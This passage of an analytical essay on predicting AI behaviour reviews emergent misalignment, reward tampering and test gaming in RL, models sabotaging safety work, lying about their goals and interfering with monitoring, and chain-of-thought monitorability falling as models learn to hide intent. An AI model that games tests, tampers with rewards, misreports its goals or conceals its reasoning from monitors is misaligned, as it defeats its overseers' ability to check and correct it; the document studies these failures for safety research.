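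Hughes and colleagues had cited both Motif and Rainbow Teaming as promising examples. The exploits weaken the case for relying on a model's judgment without an independent check, though they don't make either method useless. Dharna and colleagues go further, concluding that models trained on human data "supercharge" the old failures. Their evidence shows that training on human data doesn't prevent these failures but, like the earlier collection of anecdotes, it can't show how common they are.

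Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-ended systems are inherently hard to predict and control, and that safety work must come before their deployment. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition but draw a different conclusion, that if later results are always harder to predict, a safety check today may be a poor guide to what the system will produce next year. They also doubt that a model of interestingness will match human values, since it might favor results that are new but misleading or repetitive.

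The definition alone isn't enough to judge whether a system is dangerous. A mathematician may be unable to predict AlphaEvolve's next construction and still be confident that it will be harmless. Sheth and colleagues likewise note that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment. The learnability condition also offers some hope of finding the higher-level regularities that Ecoffet and colleagues wanted to look for, if people can keep up with the system's output.

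Hughes and colleagues agree with Sheth and colleagues on more than their papers' titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues accept that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together. The two groups disagree mainly about how much safety work should come first.

Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary RL, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for prediction. But AlphaEvolve had a fixed score, and expert mathematicians still didn't foresee which functions would exploit it. To predict what a search will favor, people need to know where the evaluator is wrong as well as what it is supposed to reward.

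One of their proposals is to restrict how far a search can move from known safe behavior. They expect more safety to mean less speed or novelty, but results from AlphaEvolve suggest that the loss can sometimes be small. After the integration exploit, Georgiev and colleagues switched to functions made of a fixed number of equal steps for several related problems. The search then had much less freedom but still improved on the previous best results.

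## Surprises that come from the human data itself

The exploits that AlphaEvolve found all raised a score. Language models have also surprised researchers with behavior that nothing in their training rewarded. After learning to do one bad thing, some models did many other bad things, apparently because such things are connected in human writing. An agent that has learned only to play a game, such as one about steering a boat, has not learned those connections, so it could not have shown this behavior.

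### Harmful advice from a model trained on insecure code

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported and named in February 2025. They analyze it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

"Emergent Misalignment" fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security vulnerability, without mentioning the flaw. As expected, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It encouraged a bored user to misuse expired medication, suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband have him killed, and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

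To measure this, Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fit human values, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers before this training, but gave them 20% of the time afterward. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same training.

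Changing the training data helped to show what caused the effect.

| What the model learned to produce | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insecure code for users who did not ask for it | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code that users asked for, for example for a class | Mostly absent |
| Help with harmful requests | No, although the model complied with such requests |
| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Yes, mainly when questions resembled the training examples |
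| Number sequences written by a model with ordinary or no instructions | None or almost none |

The insecure code was the same whether or not users had asked for it, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the assistant's answers. It is malicious to slip a vulnerability into an unsuspecting user's program, but not to supply one for a security class.

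The models trained on insecure code also typically kept refusing openly harmful requests, unlike the models trained to help with such requests, which did what users asked but didn't volunteer harm.

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with other kinds of bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. These figures come from eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the subject of the training.

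The contrast with the controls matters more than the exact rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when different judges or thresholds scored identical answers. The rate also depends on the format of the question. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, it rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

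### Whether anyone predicted it

Before announcing the result, the researchers ran a small survey asking people to predict it, without revealing that it was surprising. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the respondents did not expect it. He isn't aware of any earlier theoretical argument for this kind of generalization. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper, describes the respondents as experts and concludes that the result was highly unexpected. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behavior.

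In the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee questioned how surprising the result was, citing earlier work that found a single direction in models' internal activations that controls whether they refuse requests. If refusal depends on one direction, it isn't surprising that a narrow dataset can remove it everywhere. The researchers replied that failing to refuse a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to a harmless question. Their controls support this reply, because the models trained to help with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. The survey is also better evidence of surprise than a judgment made after seeing the result.

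Toy research gave little warning that a model trained on insecure code might praise Nazis. The closest example is the agent that collected more keys than it needed, but its mistake still concerned keys and chests. Someone reasoning from that example would expect the model only to write insecure code in new settings. Betley and colleagues also doubt that their models have a goal in this sense, since the harmful answers don't serve any common objective.

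The evidence supports the capability argument somewhat better. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and later work found that it usually grew with model size. Evans suggests in 80,000 Hours that weaker models may not fully recognize the insecure code as malicious. To do so, a model has to detect the vulnerability and infer that the user didn't ask for it and may use the code without knowing about it. But bad advice in plain language is easier to recognize, and it produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so emergent misalignment doesn't begin at a single level of capability.

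Now that researchers know about emergent misalignment, they may be able to predict parts of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations on a question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Someone who already suspects emergent misalignment could use this to find the questions most likely to reveal it.

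### A character that fits the training data

The leading explanation is that training changes what kind of character the model plays. A model trained on human text can write in the voice of many characters, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, its default. Amodei relies on this idea in his account of humanlike motivations, and Anthropic developed it further in its 2026 work on persona selection.

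Evans applies it to the insecure code. The model could learn to play an assistant that is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else, but human text contains few if any examples of such an odd personality. An assistant that is bad in many ways is a more probable fit to the same data.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of about 99.9% to the assistant being helpful, one in a thousand to it being broadly malicious, and one in a million to it being malicious only when writing code. Suppose also that a helpful assistant writes insecure code by mistake 5% of the time, and that either kind of malicious assistant writes it deliberately 80% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious in either way, rather than helpful, by 16.

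After ten examples, the broadly malicious assistant is about a billion times as probable as the helpful one. It is still 1,000 times as probable as the narrowly malicious one, because the examples fit both equally well. Only examples of good behavior on other subjects could change that ratio.

The controls fit this account. A helpful assistant will also supply insecure code when the user asks for it, so those examples are little evidence of malice. Good examples should also counteract the effect, and they do. Betley and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Training a misaligned model afterwards on a smaller number of good examples also notably reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different subject.

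Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence inside the models by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other important features concerned sarcasm and satirical bad advice. Some reasoning models wrote in their chain of thought that they should adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans warns against reading too much into this phrase because some of the answers seem to be jokes or trolling. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives a similar account, in which the models grouped the insecure code with other harmful material in their training data.

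These characters seem to come from the human text used in pretraining. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had not been trained as an assistant. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a small web application. This makes its misalignment rate hard to compare with those of the other models, but the result still counts against the theory that safety training creates the effect.

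The character account also doesn't fit all the evidence well. In the calculation, the helpful assistant almost disappears after ten examples. But after 6,000 examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. Evans describes the result as a mixture of the old helpful persona and several misaligned ones. Character also makes it hard to explain the effect of question format, since a malicious person doesn't become more malicious when asked to answer in Python. The model must have tied some of its new behavior to the form of the training examples.

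Evans also describes a case in which the misalignment was unintended. AI companies train some internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that they can measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic recently learned that models it had intended to be purely helpful had also acquired some malicious tendencies. This fits the character account, but it conflicts with the control in which training a model to help with harmful requests did not lead to broader misalignment. Differences between the two kinds of training may explain the conflict.

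### From flattery to reward tampering

Gaming a test is milder than writing insecure code, which harms the user. But RL often produces test gaming by accident, so it matters more in practice whether gaming leads to anything worse.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes an early test. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments, each rewarding a more serious form of cheating than the last. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. Finally, they gave the model access to a copy of its own training code, where it could edit the calculation of its reward, but they never trained it in this last environment.

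The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also tried to hide what it had done. A model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, that many trials would have produced about 137 cases, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Standard harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the rate considerably but not to zero.

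A prior learned from human data can explain why flattery would be related to editing code. The actions are quite different, but people would describe both as dishonest ways to please an evaluator. A robot arm that learned to flip bricks would not have this prior, so its training would not lead it to falsify a checklist.

The setup was very artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden place to plan. They made no claim about how models of the time would behave in realistic use.

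### Cheating in realistic coding tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic experiment. They used coding environments from the company's own RL training, some of which a model could pass by cheating. They told the model about possible cheats, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt.

The model learned to cheat, and it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to passing tests. According to Evans, when the researchers used it as a coding assistant on a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work. In other tests, it cooperated with malicious users. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, but that people would dislike this answer. It then replied that its goal was to be helpful and harmless.

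Three countermeasures worked: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model could still learn to cheat, but the cheating did not lead to broader misalignment.

Inoculation prompting gives a model permission to cheat during training. This would make little sense for a game agent, whose behavior depends on rewards, however people describe them. For a language model, it resembles the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code. A model that cheats with permission isn't betraying anyone, so its behavior still fits a helpful assistant.

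### Models that learned to cheat and little else

In 2026, another group trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that the models could game. The group used only RL and did not teach the models about the exploits beforehand. Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS frequently wrote phrases such as "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. In one environment designed to resist simple tricks, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

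The cheating carried over to some new environments, especially coding tasks and others where the scoring was easy to guess. But in a maze task, for example, the models rarely looked for the file that calculated the reward, though they could have found and exploited it.

Almost no broader misalignment appeared. The group ran six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, covering behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, and the scores stayed close to zero. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes interfered with monitoring but had also done so before the training. Conversations with the models at various stages revealed nothing unusual.

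The group also tried the opposite of inoculation prompting by telling the models that cheating was completely unacceptable and a sign of a broken, misaligned model. If cheating despite such an instruction makes a malicious character more probable, misalignment should have increased. Cheating fell for a while and then rose again, but the scores for broader misalignment hardly changed, which counts against the simplest version of the character account. However, the models never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts the group read, so it may have stopped influencing them much.

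Other attempts have had mixed results. Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models and found that the models consistently cheated but did not consistently become misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that training on examples of cheating in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment. Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of fairly harmless cheating, and only some of the models became misaligned in other ways.

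### Why the experiments disagree

One obvious difference is that the models already knew about the exploits. Documents about cheating may teach a model to treat many separate tricks as one trait, which it then associates with bad characters. But both Anthropic and the UK institute saw some misalignment when they mentioned the exploits only in the prompt, so the documents can't be the whole explanation.

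The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned when the group fine-tuned them on examples of bad behavior. The difference between imitation and RL could matter more. In imitation, the model has to fit bad answers that it might never have given, and a change of character is one way to do so. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts. If its usual assistant character sometimes cheats to finish a task, RL can strengthen that habit without making the character malicious. This explanation is speculative, but it agrees with the calculation in the second section, in which RL amplifies what a model already does.

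The variety of exploits might also have made a difference. A model that uses the same few tricks in every task could learn to cheat in general, while one that needs many different tricks could learn them as separate skills. But the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing their results, and some of them had expected variety to make the cheating spread more.

Human text has also changed since the first experiments. By 2026 it included many accounts of coding agents that cheat on tests but are otherwise fairly well behaved. A model trained on this text may associate cheating with that kind of agent instead of with villains. If so, the same RL could have different effects on models trained a year or two apart, and results from older models would be a poor guide to newer ones even if nothing else had changed.

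A less interesting possibility is that the group's RL was too short or poorly tuned. The group had particular trouble training Kimi. Other researchers also report that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment through RL failed and were not published, so the published experiments may make the effect look more reliable than it is.

### How reviewers grade the evidence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of behavior that could make AI systems hard to control. Three of the reviewers rated each study separately on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote:

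- Construct validity: whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure, such as real deception and not memorized text.
- Content validity: whether it covers the full range of that property.
- External validity: whether the findings carry over to real use.

A study with an insufficient grade on any of these counted as speculative evidence. A study whose grades mostly called for caution made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its findings. "Highly plausible" required mostly reasonable grades. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the behavior.

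None of the eight properties reached the highest grade. Reward hacking, strategic deception and goal misgeneralization were all weakly plausible. The grade for reward hacking was based on two studies with consistent results. The evidence included simple gaming spreading to reward tampering, but the rates were low and nobody had confirmed it under natural conditions. Situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, was weakly implausible, but a more generous scoring rule could have reversed this.

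No study had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous behavior, since they would have to let that behavior happen in realistic conditions. So language-model experiments, like toy environments, may fail to predict what happens in real use.

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its grade for situational awareness doesn't reflect newer models' greater ability to recognize tests. It also favored influential studies, which tend to report striking results. Uuk and colleagues point out that this bias should have raised the grades, yet most properties were still graded only "weakly plausible".

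### Human characters or alien drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect future surprises to be much less human. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behavior in training. They think a much more powerful system with such drives would pursue a world containing almost nothing people value, and people couldn't stop it. They often compare AI training to the way natural selection produced human desires.

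Carlsmith examined this argument in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He doubts that the drives will necessarily be so alien. Natural selection couldn't direct humans toward genetic fitness itself because early humans had no concept of it. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its training, so later training can use them. He acknowledges that a model may understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks early understanding makes the motivation more likely.

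He also thinks pessimists treat the evidence unevenly. They cite a badly behaved chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but they don't count well-behaved ones as evidence that it is easy. In the worst cases so far, models mostly pursued goals that people can understand, tried to finish a task, or shifted into a recognizable persona. When he wrote this, he had seen no especially worrying case of a model turning against people to pursue a truly strange goal.

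Emergent misalignment supports him on this point. The models praised Nazis and recommended a hitman, as a clichéd villain might. Nobody predicted the behavior, but its content came from familiar human material. The character account therefore helps explain the form a surprise takes. To predict a surprise, researchers would also need to know which character a model will infer from its training data, and the cheating experiments show that they can't yet reliably tell.

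But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose main concern is much more powerful systems. Most of the models that acted like recognizable villains had received a small amount of extra training on bad examples, and long RL may have different effects. In their report on o3, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no instance of the model taking on a misaligned persona, although it increasingly reasoned about graders. GPT-OSS cheated but didn't act like a villain either. Current tests can't tell us whether such models are pursuing success in a way any student would recognize or have motives that are less human than their words suggest.

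Carlsmith takes the second possibility seriously. He gets a sense of a "strange, alien mind" from some of the chains of thought that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in their work on scheming. He thinks it quite plausible that if we fully understood current systems, we would find very strange motivations, and that these would persist or grow stranger in more powerful systems.

He disagrees more strongly with the claim that alien drives would make disaster inevitable. That would follow if developers had to build a system that could safely rule the world according to its own values, because small errors in those values could be disastrous. But developers can aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, resist shutdown or escape. Such a system needs a reliable aversion to certain actions, which doesn't have to resemble a human conscience. He compares this to image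 classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though adversarial examples can fool them.

This reply depends on the aversion holding in situations that developers haven't tested. Carlsmith accepts that alien motivations would make this harder to predict. A system that cares about long-term results might also look for harmful strategies that its aversions don't cover, much as the Avida organisms found ways around each version of Ofria's test. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such a system could be safe. But he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down opportunities for power.

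## Whether people can foresee and read what language models do

If starting from human data makes language models easier to understand, people should be able to predict what a model will do and learn its reasons from what it writes. Researchers have tested both, but the work on prediction is mostly about whether a model will answer correctly, and much less often about whether it will behave well.

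### What people infer from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to another. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects including mathematics, literature and law.

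For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's estimate for the second, so the researchers looked for pairs that were more likely to matter. The changes people did make were fairly consistent. BERT, a small language model trained on the responses, predicted which pairs would change people's estimates, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct.

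The models didn't generalize as people expected. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one problem but failed at a nearly identical one. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A more capable model can perform worse in practice if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If people notice A's limits and give it only arithmetic, A is always right. If they conclude that B can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, B is right only two-thirds of the time.

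To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's confidence matched each model's answers. Write y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, b for the person's confidence that the answer will be correct, and α for the weight on mistakes. The score for one question, before scaling, is

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Someone who gains 1 from a correct answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if they think its chance of being correct is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold, it scored lowest, with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, with 0.392.

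Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes do serious harm, but GPT-4 scores only slightly worse than Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, a model's score is close to one minus people's average confidence in it on the questions it got wrong. That confidence is about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. BERT estimated these beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference could be chance. The more worrying result is that, for each of the eight models, people's estimated confidence was around 60% on the questions that model got wrong.

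### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked whether errors occur where people expect them. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rescheduling an agenda. They gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, a human estimate of the percentage of people who would fail it. The score depended on the number of digits carried for addition and the number of letters for anagrams.

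Models failed more often on questions that people considered hard, so human expectations did help predict failures. But models were rarely reliable even on easy questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at 3913 + 92. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty.

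The newer models also showed fewer signs of having failed. Early models often produced text that was obviously not an answer, whereas models trained to follow instructions tended to give plausible wrong answers. In a second study, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even when they could see that the question was hard. They did well only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

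Both 2024 studies are out of date as measurements of ability. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or long chains of reasoning, and a current agent can run a program to add two numbers. Their distinction between making fewer errors and making them in predictable places is still useful, because a model can do the first without the second. The studies show that a human prior doesn't make errors humanlike, but they can't show whether it makes errors more predictable, because neither included a system trained without human data.

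### Predicting success from what a task demands

Several of the same researchers later replaced people's impressions of difficulty with ratings of each question on 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or more" (*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with the consensus of five people.

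A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One reasoning model with 14 billion parameters had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, has demands of only 2 and 1 on these scales, and the model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. It answered only 13.3% correctly on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 or 5 on some scales. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so a single average would not have shown this difference.

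The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A calibration error of 0.01 means that the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average. Predicting from a language model's average score alone would give an AUROC of 0.5. A competing predictor, trained directly on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar questions, but its AUROC dropped to 0.79 on new tasks.

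This is good evidence for part of the human-data argument. The scales describe questions in terms people understand, and they draw partly on psychologists' work on human abilities. Those terms helped predict where language models fail, including on tasks the predictor had not seen.

Predictions did not consistently get worse as models became more capable. On familiar questions, the AUROC was 0.79 for Babbage, a very weak early model, 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for o1. But the team's preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports that on new benchmarks the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. RL does not readily explain the larger drop, because four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating another model's output. The researchers suspect that their set had too few questions hard enough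 to make the best models fail.

The method predicts what a model is able to do, but not how it will behave. If we can tell from the ratings that a programming task is beyond a model, we can expect it not to solve the task honestly, but we still don't know whether it will admit failure or tamper with the tests. The ratings help estimate h in the earlier formula for the gaming rate, (1 − h) · f · u, but not u, the model's willingness to cheat. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for propensities and values that matter for safety.

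### Forecasting what training will do

Predicting how a model will behave often means predicting what its training will do, and researchers surveyed before emergent misalignment was announced did not foresee it. Forecasters might improve with practice, and several groups have built tests of this kind of prediction that people or language models can take.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests how well a forecaster can predict which of two research ideas will work better on a set of benchmarks. For example, the ideas might be two methods for getting a model to break its rules, and the forecaster predicts which succeeds more often. The hypothesis was that language models could beat human experts at this because they can absorb far more papers. The test used ideas and results from published work, plus 35 ideas that recruited researchers implemented. The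 added ideas are useful because a model may remember a published result.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used a larger test of 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the winner 20.13% of the time before training on such pairs and 77.1% afterwards. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 20.13% probably reflects unusable answers or a consistent bias as well as a lack of foresight. The trained model still beat guessing by a substantial margin, about 27 percentage points, and the trained small models beat frontier models.

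Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they used models to predict people's expectations. BERT, trained on more than 18,000 responses, did much better than GPT-4 did after seeing ten examples. In both studies, a forecaster with a long record of outcomes did better than a more capable one without that record. This fits Lehman and colleagues' observation that researchers who work with digital evolution gradually develop better intuitions about it.

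*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests predictions of misbehavior directly, whereas choosing the more successful research idea is mostly a question about competence. The forecaster learns which model researchers will train, on what data, and how they will evaluate it, then predicts whether a particular failure will appear. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

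The study compares four kinds of forecaster: an unaided frontier model, the target model predicting its own behavior, a forecaster that also sees how weaker models turned out after training on the same data, and a model trained to forecast. It concludes that frontier models are "not naturally good at alignment forecasting". This weakness matters most when AI systems run fine-tuning experiments themselves and nobody checks each new model afterwards.

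Language models seem better at predicting how people behave than how models behave after fine-tuning. They can predict the results of social science experiments, according to the title of a *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, which is cited in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). A difference would make sense, because human text contains far more descriptions of people's behavior than of fine-tuned models' behavior. It would also suggest that knowledge of people is of limited use in predicting how language models respond to training. But the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the comparison is weak evidence until someone tests the same forecasters on both.

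Researchers can forecast a model's behavior more easily once the model exists and they can measure it. Jones and colleagues predicted how often system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would make a misaligned choice more than 50% likely on at least one question. The forecasts were accurate, but the questions came from small synthetic sets with multiple-choice answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently in a more open-ended situation.

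### Plans in plain language

People may not need to predict a model's behavior if they can read its plan before it acts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is possible with language agents, because anyone can open the file that contains an agent's goals and plans.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident had a written backstory and a running record of what it had observed. A language model used these to plan the resident's day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day trying to win votes. An observer could explain his behavior in terms of what he wanted and believed, as they would a person's.

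Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. Live commentators thought its 37th move in one match was a mistake, but the move was crucial to AlphaGo's win. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that systems whose decisions can't be explained in terms of reasons are hard to predict and could defeat people with unfamiliar strategies.

They compare the neural network inside a language agent to a human brain, whose connections are also uninterpretable even though people can explain their plans. Their argument depends on whether the agent's stated reasons govern its choices. They suggest asking it for the advantages and disadvantages of a plan, and expect its answers to match how it would change the plan if circumstances changed. For example, if an agent says it chose the train because the fare was low, a large increase in the fare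 should make it reconsider.

Some evidence from the time suggested otherwise. Turpin and colleagues found that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and that the models could then justify that answer with a chain of reasoning that didn't mention the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent's prompts would not contain such suggestions, and that GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tested it. The second point is relevant, but the first is much weaker now because current agents read web pages, files and one another's messages, any of which may contain suggestions.

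The July attack on Hugging Face supports the claim about legibility better than the claim about safety. The agents wrote down enough for investigators to work out roughly what they were trying to do, but nobody read it in time to stop them. Plans written in plain language help only if a person or another model is reading them as the agents work.

The 2023 argument also depended on the assumption that an agent's sentences would stay informative. Developers of reasoning models now apply RL to text that includes the chain of thought, so training can change how a model expresses its plans as well as what it plans to do.

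### When training changes the reasoning

In 2025, Bowen Baker, who had led the hide-and-seek study, and colleagues at OpenAI examined reasoning models that had learned to game tests. The models' chains of thought often included explicit statements of intent to do so. The human-data argument was right on this point, since no toy agent has produced such a statement before exploiting a loophole.

The researchers then penalized the models during training for reasoning that revealed such an intention. The models stated it less openly but kept gaming the tests. Ofria's filter for fast-replicating organisms had a comparable effect in Avida. In both cases, selection acted on the visible sign of a behavior and left other ways of getting the same benefit. The Avida story could have served as a warning here, but so could the everyday experience of punishing a child for admitting to something.

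RL may also make a model's reasoning harder to read even when training doesn't penalize the content of that reasoning. In some of the o3 reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in 2025, words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" appear where they have no obvious meaning. These words might be a private shorthand that helps the model, or habits that training reinforced by accident. Readers can't easily tell which, and that uncertainty already makes the reasoning less legible.

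The earlier calculation suggests why a model might stop writing in ordinary English. Under a KL penalty, a model that starts out writing English will continue to if no other style earns more reward. But suppose a shorthand has a prior probability of one in a thousand and raises the average reward by just 0.01, perhaps because it fits more thought into a limited space. At β = 0.001, a value that Yue and colleagues tried, that increase multiplies the shorthand's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it would end up in about 96% of attempts.

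Real training might never produce a shorthand that useful. The example only shows that when the penalty is weak, a very small advantage can outweigh a strong preference for normal language.

### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is roughly how well a person or model reading the chain of thought can detect misbehavior. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" and reports lower monitorability for most output lengths.

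OpenAI bases its concern largely on tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. So the result shows that the chain of thought has become less dependable evidence, but not that Astra routinely conceals what it is doing.

The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior. This is encouraging, but fewer flags can mean less misbehavior, less detection or both.

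The number of flags becomes harder to interpret as monitorability falls. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90% of the cases, so they flag 90 and miss 10. If Astra misbehaves 50 times and monitors are equally effective, they flag 45 cases and miss 5. But if Astra misbehaves 75 times and monitors catch only 60%, they also flag 45 cases and miss 30. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI also reports that Astra was better at staying within its authorized scope in a new suite of alignment evaluations.

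The overview doesn't identify a cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. A model with this design can do more computation before it writes any text. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

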